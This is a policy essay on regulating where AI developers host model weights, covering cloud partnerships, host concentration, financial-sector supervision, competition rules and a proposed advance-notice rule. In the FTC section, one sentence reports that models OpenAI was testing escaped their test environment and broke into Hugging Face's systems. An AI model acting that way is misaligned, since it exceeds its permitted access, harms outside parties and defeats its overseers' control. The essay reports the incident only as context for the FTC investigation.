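In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff used documents from the companies to report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The deals gave the cloud companies certain rights to be consulted and, in some cases, a degree of control or exclusivity. They also required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for the developers to switch cloud providers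 and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others can't get.

A host that owns part of a developer loses money if the developer's model weights leak. Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion when it went public, which would make Amazon's 9 percent stake worth $135 billion to $180 billion. A leak that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost Amazon $13.5 billion to $18 billion. This gives Amazon a fairly strong incentive to guard the machines well. SpaceXAI, a rival with no reported stake in Anthropic, doesn't appear to have that incentive.

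On the other hand, a host that owns part of a developer has a reason to keep quiet about a breach. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mostly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Amazon's staff found signs that someone had copied Claude's weights, reporting this promptly could reduce Amazon's profits. An overseer should therefore be careful about treating a host's report as an independent check on the developer. The same applies where a developer has a financial interest in its host. OpenAI, for example, has lent Cerebras $1 billion and has the right to buy Cerebras shares.

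### Rejecting a host that nobody can replace

If an overseer decided that Oracle's security was inadequate and told OpenAI to move its models elsewhere, OpenAI would have to replace the capacity Oracle is building for it, which is up to 4.5 gigawatts. TensorWave's new contract covers 457 megawatts, so OpenAI would need about ten contracts of that size, all with hosts that had the machines ready.

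Such hosts are scarce. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (roughly 6,200 a day) and that customers used the capacity almost as fast as it arrived. Jassy had an interest in describing strong demand, but Anthropic, a buyer, describes the same shortage. It warns that it competes for computing power with larger companies that develop their own models and own their data centres, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

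Switching providers is also slow for technical reasons. Google and Amazon supply chips of their own design, and a developer has to adapt its software to each. Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming" and could make its use of computing power less efficient.

Minimum-spend contracts add to the cost of leaving a cloud supplier. AIStockWire reports that Anthropic can end its contracts of this kind with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, and that it can drop some late deliveries from Microsoft. The report doesn't mention an overseer's objection as grounds for ending a contract, although the contracts may well have other clauses for changes in the law. Without such a clause, Anthropic could have to leave Amazon and still pay it an average of $11 billion a year.

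An overseer in this position might threaten to reject a large host, but the developer would have good reason to doubt the threat. A threat to reject TensorWave would be much more credible. But if the overseer regularly rejected small hosts like TensorWave, developers would learn that only notices about small hosts cause trouble, and they would store more of their weights with the companies that are hardest to reject.

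Instead of rejecting a host altogether, the overseer could object to one badly secured site, or ask a developer to keep its most capable unreleased model off a particular host while continuing to serve older models there. These measures would affect less capacity, so a developer could comply with them.

### When overseers use the same hosts

Public bodies rent from the same companies. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, uses Microsoft 365. In March 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor found that this use broke data protection rules, partly because the Commission hadn't specified clearly enough what data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The Commission changed the arrangement but kept Microsoft as its supplier, and the supervisor closed the case in July 2025.

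The US Defense Department also kept using Microsoft after learning about the company's engineers in China. Replacing a supplier that runs an agency's email, documents and logins can take years, and officials know this when they decide how hard to press the company.

This creates two practical problems for AI oversight. An outage at a shared host could stop a developer's service and also keep the overseer from opening the notice that lists where the weights are. An overseer might also store a critical report about a host on the host's own machines. Neither problem is very difficult to solve. The overseer could cheaply keep its register and emergency contacts on a separate system, because these files are small. Reducing an agency's general dependence on one company is much harder, and an AI overseer would probably have little say over its government's choice of supplier.

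### Direct supervision of hosts

Financial regulators have dealt with concentration by supervising some hosts directly. Under the EU's DORA rules, the European financial authorities named 19 critical technology providers in November 2025. The list includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as the data-centre landlords Equinix and InterXion. It includes no specialist GPU clouds or AI developers.

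The European authorities can demand information from these providers, inspect them and recommend changes, including to how they subcontract. A provider that refuses to give information or allow an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations aren't binding, but if a provider ignores one, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. Regulators therefore still have to act through a host's customers to reject it, and one that wanted thousands of banks to leave AWS would have the same problem as an AI overseer that wanted developers to leave.

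The UK has a similar system for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four, effective 13 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others in November, bringing the total to nine. Designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to regulators, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). Regulators can also make and enforce rules for them.

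Both systems are meant to keep financial services running. In the UK, oversight covers a host's services only where they are important to the financial sector. The joint announcement *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (Bank of England, 2026) describes the aim as reducing the risk that one disruption spreads across the financial system.

A developer's weights could gain some protection indirectly. If a British bank uses Claude through AWS, better locks and monitoring in the data centre serving the bank would protect everything in the building. But if a technician copied the weights without disrupting the bank's service or leaking its data, the host probably wouldn't have to report it to the financial regulators. The weights may also be in a data centre that serves no British bank.

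The UK could extend the system to AI developers. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating critical AI and cloud providers, and it has since said that the government may need to consider specific AI firms as banks use AI more, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). Extending it would let regulators ask a developer directly about its hosts. The legal purpose would still be financial stability, so regulators would have less reason to ask about a copy that no bank uses.

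### The competition inquiries

Competition authorities, by contrast, want to make it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. In June 2026, the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it provisionally considered their clouds "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a law on very large platforms. It cited high switching costs and found that AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" in how customers choose a cloud, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. AWS has about 30 percent of the European market and Microsoft about 25 percent.

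The Commission hadn't issued a final decision by 4 December, but unnamed sources expected one within weeks (TechRadar, *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, 2026). Gatekeepers would have six months to comply with duties that include making their services work with rivals' and not favouring their own products (The Business Times, *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*, 2026). Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. Amazon argues that the rules would hurt Europe's competitiveness, and Microsoft argues that the Commission overlooked Google's growth (Maruccia, *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*). Google gained three percentage points of the world market in a year, which gives some support to Microsoft's argument.

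An inquiry for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched cloud provider each year. It recommended that the authority consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the authority impose specific rules on them. The authority was still considering this in March 2026 and does not appear to have designated either cloud business since.

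Neither inquiry is about the security of model weights, but both could help an overseer. A developer that can switch hosts more easily has less excuse for staying with one the overseer distrusts. The effect may be small for the largest developers, whose main obstacle to moving is the shortage of machines.

The Digital Markets Act forbids a gatekeeper to use non-public data that its business users generate or provide on its platform to compete with them. If the Commission designates AWS under the Act, and a developer stores model weights there to serve European users, the weights would arguably count as such data. Amazon would then break the Act if it used them to improve its own models. This reading is untested, and the duty wouldn't require Amazon to stop anyone else from stealing the weights.

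### Would more hosts be safer?

There is a reasonable case for leaving developers with a few large hosts. AWS, Google and Microsoft can spend far more on security than a new GPU cloud, and they have defended valuable targets for years. Many small hosts couldn't afford to develop anything like AWS's Nitro System. An overseer with ten inspectors could also examine three companies much more thoroughly than thirty.

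This case is stronger for the company as a whole than for each of its buildings. A large cloud company may have dozens of regions, and inspecting its headquarters won't show whether someone left a rack open in one of those regions. Large hosts also attract more capable attackers, and a single flaw in their management software could expose several developers' weights at once. Microsoft is one of the most experienced hosts in the world, and its use of engineers in China still went unnoticed for years.

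To see how the number of hosts affects outages and theft, suppose each host has a 5 percent chance per year of a week-long outage and a 1 percent chance of losing a developer's weights to a thief. Suppose also that the hosts are independent. Both numbers are invented.

| Hosts with usable weights | Chance that every host has an outage during the year | Chance that at least one has an outage | Chance of at least one theft |
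|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% | 2.97% |
| 6 | Almost zero | 26.5% | 5.85% |

With three hosts instead of one, a total shutdown becomes very unlikely, but the chance of theft nearly triples. The gain in reliability depends on spare capacity. If each host carries a third of the work and none has room for more, an outage at one host will cut off a third of the developer's service, and such outages will happen almost three times as often. On average, the developer will then lose as much service as it would with one host.

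Theft of a model's weights is also permanent, unlike an outage, because nobody can recall the stolen copies. Consistent with this, RAND recommended in 2024 that developers keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, an overseer should probably accept more outages in exchange for fewer usable copies. A model that hospitals or emergency services depend on might justify the opposite choice, particularly if it isn't very dangerous.

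Treating each host's risks as independent overstates how much extra hosts protect against outages, because hosts share chip suppliers, power grids and companies like Cloudflare, and so sometimes fail together. It may also overstate the risk of theft, since a thief who gets in through the developer's own staff doesn't need any particular host. The security of the weakest host matters more than the number of hosts. If two hosts each have a 0.5 percent chance of theft, the combined risk is about 1 percent, and adding a third with a 3 percent chance raises it to nearly 4 percent.

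Location also complicates the choice. Most of Anthropic's data centres are in the United States, and the company is expanding abroad to reduce its exposure to American power failures and bans on new construction, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. This should help with outages, but it also puts the model weights within reach of more governments. Anthropic names state-backed attackers among the threats to its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

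A developer can get some protection against outages, without much added risk of theft, by storing an encrypted copy of its model weights with a second host and decrypting it only if the first host fails. The developer would keep the key, so the second host's staff would have nothing usable to steal until then. The developer would have to reserve machines that normally do other work, such as research that can wait, and practise the switch so that it doesn't depend on the failed host's help. An overseer comparing such plans would need to count hosts that hold decrypted weights separately from those that hold only encrypted backups.

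## What can an overseer do with advance notice?

An overseer that learns of a hosting plan early can suggest changes while they are still easy to make. But it usually needs some other legal power to make the developer answer questions, accept conditions or cancel the move. Advance notice also has a downside, and how serious it is depends mostly on how long the developer has to wait.

### The powers that notice doesn't include

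Ostrel, the invented California developer, plans to copy its model weights to a GPU cloud on 1 March. Until Ostrel signs the hosting contract, it can ask for locked cages or daily entry logs as part of the deal, and the GPU cloud has reason to agree because it wants the business. After signing, the GPU cloud can refuse or charge extra. Once the model is running there, Ostrel may also have to take machines out of service to fix a problem. An overseer that has notice before Ostrel signs can point out a flaw without needing any other power, and Ostrel may well listen, since it doesn't want its weights stolen either.

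Notice also lets an overseer ask more specific questions, but a developer can ignore them unless the law requires an answer. The EU's AI Office can require answers, while New York's office may only be able to request them.

An overseer can set conditions only if it has the power to approve plans, or can object to them and offer to drop the objection. It might require Ostrel to keep control of the keys and to secure a right for outside auditors to inspect the site. If the law covers only developers, the GPU cloud has to grant that right in the hosting contract, which is another reason to raise it before the contract is signed. The condition should also specify who chooses the auditor and who gets the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on developers' safety and security claims, notes that most outside assessments rely on public information. When assessors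 see more, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

Companies can also deceive inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly smuggling chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of a company's representatives against those the company submitted in advance, and to test that the equipment works. They add that inspectors need a record of which machines should be in the building. A good hosting notice could supply that record. Looking for an extra copy of the weights would be harder, because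 a file has no serial number and could be on any disk.

To stop a move, an overseer needs a clear legal power to object and a penalty large enough that the developer won't simply pay it. Even then, the threat is weak if the developer has no other host. An overseer that can only approve or refuse a plan will probably let most flawed plans through, because a refusal would seem too drastic. It should be able to object until the developer fixes a particular problem.

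An overseer can also compare the developer's account with the host's, if it has power over both. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships within 45 days. It asked both the developers and the cloud companies for their agreements, any governance or oversight rights, and the topics of their regular meetings. Axios' *FTC opens inquiry into Big Tech AI investments* (2024) reports that the FTC used a power to study business practices without a specific law enforcement purpose. FTC staff published their report a year after the orders.

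The FTC already knew about those partnerships, which involved billions of dollars in investment. Without notice, an overseer may never hear of a smaller hosting contract, and so couldn't question either side about it.

| What the overseer wants to do | Power it needs besides notice |
|---|---|
| Suggest a change | None |
| Get answers from the developer | Power to demand information |
| Set conditions | Power to approve or object |
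| Stop the move | Power to approve or object, with a serious penalty |
| Compare the two accounts | Power to demand information from the host as well |

### Is it better to review a move before or after it happens?

A simple formula gives a rough answer:

Value of a review = p × q × (L − C) − D

- p is the chance that the plan has a serious flaw.
- q is the chance that the review finds it.
- L is the expected loss that fixing the flaw avoids.
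- C is the cost of fixing it.
- D is the cost of any delay that the review causes.

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose Ostrel's plan has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and the overseer has a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If nobody fixes it, there is a 2 percent chance that someone steals the weights during the two-year contract, and the theft would do $10 billion of harm. The expected loss from an unfixed flaw is 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million. Fixing it costs $2 million before the move and $30 million afterwards.

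If the overseer reviews the plan beforehand and causes no delay, the value is:

0.10 × 0.50 × ($200 million − $2 million) = $9.9 million

Now suppose that Ostrel reports the move at the end of March and the overseer gets the flaw fixed at the end of April. The weights have then been exposed for 2 of the 24 months. If the risk is spread evenly over the contract, the fix avoids 22/24 of the loss, or about $183 million:

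0.10 × 0.50 × ($183 million − $30 million) ≈ $7.7 million

Advance review is therefore worth about $2.2 million more, before counting delay. If Ostrel has rented 2,000 chips at $3 an hour each, leaving them idle costs $144,000 a day, which would cancel that advantage after about 15 days.

| Case | Review before the move | Review after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrel files early and loses no time | $9.9 million | $7.7 million |
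| The machines stand idle for 30 days | $5.6 million | $7.7 million |
| Idle for 30 days, but half the risk of theft falls in the first two months | $5.6 million | $3.5 million |
| Idle for 30 days, and only 1 percent of plans have a serious flaw | −$3.3 million | $0.8 million |

The third case is fairly plausible. A thief who already works at the host has no reason to wait, and copying the weights takes about half an hour.

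In the last case, advance notice isn't worth its cost. Nor is it worth the cost if 10 percent of plans are flawed but the overseer finds only 5 percent of the flaws, perhaps because nobody has time to read the filings. Advance notice also makes little sense for one more copy at a site the overseer has recently reviewed, or for an encrypted backup to which only Ostrel has the key, since a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing it.

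The calculation so far assumes that Ostrel fixes whatever the overseer finds. But suppose Ostrel would bear only a tenth of the harm from a theft, and the public would bear the rest. Before the move, the fix costs Ostrel $2 million and saves it an expected $20 million, so it would probably agree without being forced. After the move, the fix costs $30 million and saves Ostrel an expected $18 million or so, so it would rather leave the flaw alone. An overseer that can't order changes may therefore get quite a lot from early notice but nothing from late notice. I think this is the best argument for advance notice under the current state laws, which give overseers few powers over hosting.

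### Cloud companies as a second source

Most proposals for having hosts report on their customers go back to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), although Microsoft had already called for something similar. Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious activity, and Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to do the same for customers that use enough computing power to train a leading model. A host would record the customer's directors, owners and stated purpose, and look into anyone the customer sublet the machines to. It would report customers that matched a government list of high-risk features. The host could measure usage from the chip-hours it billed, without looking at the customer's code or data.

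*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four jobs for hosts: securing the models, keeping records, checking what customers report, and cutting off customers that break the rules. In one of its examples, a developer has to notify the government before a large training run. Before it provides the machines, the host can demand proof that the developer has done so. The host also compares the developer's account with its actual usage and flags any mismatch.

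That last idea would work well for hosting notices. If the GPU cloud weren't allowed to switch on Ostrel's machines without a receipt from the overseer, Ostrel would be unlikely to forget to file. The host would only have to check the receipt, not judge the plan. A dishonest host could ignore the rule, but then both it and Ostrel would be breaking the law.

Hosts are less useful for finding weights. Heim and colleagues think a host can probably tell large-scale training from large-scale use of a finished model, and estimate how much computing each takes. The host can't currently check finer details, such as which data a customer trained on, without seeing the customer's code or data. Hosts also meter traffic, so the GPU cloud might notice two terabytes arriving from Ostrel, but an encrypted model looks much like any other encrypted file. The overseer would learn more by asking the host who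 can open the racks and which subcontractors it uses, since the host knows this better than Ostrel does.

Heim and colleagues also warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the host and the developer are the same company or close partners. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for hosts. They think the US would need new legislation, because its existing powers over cloud customers mostly concern foreigners and its powers over domestic companies don't provide for continuous checking.

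Later work has mostly extended the scheme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have regulators inspect the hosts' customer records, usage logs and system settings. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups the duties that governments might place on AI companies, including giving notice before a large training run and reporting their physical security and cybersecurity to the government. The security reports are close to a hosting notice but don't specifically cover a change of host. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that hosts' identification and record-keeping duties could in principle cover running models as well as training them.

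These proposals are still less useful for small hosting arrangements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on work that uses thousands of leading chips for months. Ostrel could put a full copy of its weights on a handful of machines, far below that scale. A hosting rule therefore needs to cover access to the weights, however little computing power is involved.

Overseers would also have trouble combining hosts' records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing and usage records as ready to use today, but each host has only its own, and these records don't cover machines that a developer owns. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

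Privacy is another difficulty. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites criticism that customer identification conflicts with privacy rules, and questions whether monitoring customers' activity would be legally and commercially viable at the necessary scale. A hosting notice raises fewer of these problems because it describes a contract between companies and doesn't require anyone to read users' conversations.

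*Beyond Training* also relays an argument that capable models with published weights make control through cloud companies partly obsolete, because people can run those models anywhere. This is a good objection to using hosts to control what people do with AI, but a weaker one to hosting notices, which are meant to protect unpublished weights.

### The FTC's demands in 2026

The FTC's investigation of AI companies shows what a regulator can do without advance notice. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas on 14 October. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI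 over safety incidents*).

The FTC sent AI companies demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It also planned to send demands to third parties. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

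The FTC's tools are much stronger than a notice because the agency can compel answers and may be able to use the evidence in a lawsuit. It used its existing authority over unfair or deceptive practices, so it didn't need a new AI law. That authority also limits the investigation, since the FTC has to connect what it finds to consumer harm. A badly guarded server room might qualify if the developer had misled customers about its security, but the connection is less obvious if the developer had made no promises about security.

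The main weakness is timing, since the subpoenas went out 12 weeks after OpenAI's July disclosure. That may be reasonable for an investigation of past conduct, but it would be far too slow to stop someone copying weights. The FTC also has to know which third parties should get a demand. A register of hosts would help it decide, so the two approaches work better together.

The federal Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, has also announced an industry-wide duty to report and fix incidents immediately. The duty could get officials involved sooner after something goes wrong, but moving weights to a new host isn't an incident, so Ostrel would have nothing to report on 1 March.

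### Objections to advance notice

Developers would probably complain most about delay. Computing power is scarce, and a host may give the machines to a rival if Ostrel has to wait. The worked example suggests that this objection is serious if a rule leaves machines idle, but weak if the review happens while the host is still installing them. Ostrel could file a short notice before it signs in December, give the details in January and copy the weights on 1 March as planned. Its contract would need a clause letting it withdraw or delay if the overseer objects, and a host with plenty of other customers might charge for that.

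A central list of hosts could also help thieves, mainly through its security details. A thief who learned that twelve technicians can open Ostrel's racks, and that nobody checks the entry logs until the following week, would know whom to bribe and how long the theft might go unnoticed. The names of the large hosts wouldn't help them much, since developers advertise many of them and others appear in company filings. As with exact addresses, the overseer could read the security details at the developer's office and keep only a count of the people with access.

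The staff shortage is harder to solve. Avellar and Grunewald describe the US export control agency as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully close the gap. They propose that the agency accredit private auditors to do some of the checking, though no such accreditation system exists yet. The auditors would, among other things, check how much computing power each cloud company provides to its customers, a check that Avellar and Grunewald rate as moderately effective and relatively invasive.

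Reviewing hosting notices needn't take as much work as export control. As an invented example, if ten developers each add six hosts a year, the overseer gets 60 filings. At five working days each, they would take 300 days, or less than two full-time reviewers. Inspections would add to that, but the total seems manageable if the rule covers new hosts but not routine copies. The reviewers would have to understand data-centre security, and people with that expertise are expensive to hire.

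A filing that the overseer doesn't read can be worse than no filing, because after a theft the developer could point out that it had told the overseer everything. Microsoft similarly defended its use of engineers in China by saying that it had disclosed the system. Companies also notice when nobody enforces a reporting rule. Egan and Heim recount that between 1972 and 1985, US regulators didn't enforce banks' duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

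Firms might split arrangements to avoid a notice, as some bank customers did under the same banking rule. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so these customers spread their money across several days or accounts, and Congress eventually made this a crime. Ostrel could put 60 percent of a model's weights with one host and 40 percent with another, then argue that neither holds the model. It could also call a full copy a "test" or a "temporary backup". A rule can deal with most of this by adding together everything a developer and its affiliates place with outside hosts over a year, whatever the parties call it.

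Hosts could help catch splitting by sharing information with each other, but Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict this. It would be simpler for each host to report to the overseer, which could then compare the reports.

The notice rule needs an exception for emergencies. If Ostrel finds an intruder at its old host, a 30-day wait would leave the weights within the intruder's reach. Ostrel should be able to move them at once and report the move within a day or so. Because developers could start using the exception routinely, the permission should expire after perhaps 30 days unless Ostrel files a full notice. Ideally, developers would also name a standby host that the overseer could review before an emergency.

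Walker reports that Ferguson has accused AI firms of wanting regulation as a "moat" against smaller competitors. A notice rule could similarly put small GPU clouds at a disadvantage, since a developer can avoid the paperwork by staying with a host it has already reported. The overseer could reduce this problem by reviewing a host once and reusing the results for the host's other customers.

### Choices for a drafter

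The rule has to say which moves require advance notice. I would start with any move that gives a new company, country or operator access to usable weights, including sending a copy to an outside evaluator.

Developers could list encrypted backups and extra copies at reviewed sites in a register instead of giving advance notice. They should probably give notice for evaluation logs only when the logs contain dangerous material or the host will hold the only copy.

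The contents of the filing depend on when it is due. Before signing, Ostrel can name the host, its ultimate owners, the country and the material it plans to move. It may not yet know which technicians will service the machines or how the logs will work. A single filing would therefore either contain guesses or arrive after the contract is signed. Two filings take more work but avoid both problems. The second should cover keys, physical entry, logs and the people who read them, and Ostrel should correct it if the arrangement changes.

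The drafter has to decide when the review period starts. If it starts only when the overseer accepts a filing as complete, an overworked office can delay a move indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more documents. If it starts on receipt, a developer can file an almost empty form and wait for the period to end. One compromise is to give the overseer ten days to reject a filing as incomplete, after which a 30-day period runs whatever happens. Ostrel would then have to file its details by about 20 January to be sure of moving on 1 March.

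If the overseer doesn't respond to a notice, the law could let the move go ahead, which suits most models. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a drafter might reasonably require consent instead, accepting that a slow overseer would hold up some safe moves. In either case, the law should state that silence isn't a finding that the host is secure and doesn't prevent the overseer from acting later. Otherwise developers will treat an unanswered notice as approval.

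An overseer can easily lose sight of subcontractors in a long hosting chain. The developer could list everyone with physical or remote access, and each host could confirm its own suppliers directly to the overseer. Under the November 2026 export rule, suppliers of advanced chips must tell buyers that a later change to a restricted use will need Commerce's authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A hosting law could similarly require each company in the chain to state in its contracts that its suppliers must report new subcontractors before they get access. Enforcing this against a maintenance firm abroad would be difficult, so the developer should remain responsible for keeping out companies that don't report.

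The drafter also has to decide who may read the filings. Other regulators may need the host's name, particularly after a breach, but few need its security details. The law should exempt those details from public-records requests, since a thief could otherwise get them from records released to a journalist. The public could still get a yearly count of each developer's hosts and the countries where they operate. The host should see the parts that describe its own site, but not the developer's plans for moving to a competitor, because it can correct mistakes about its site.
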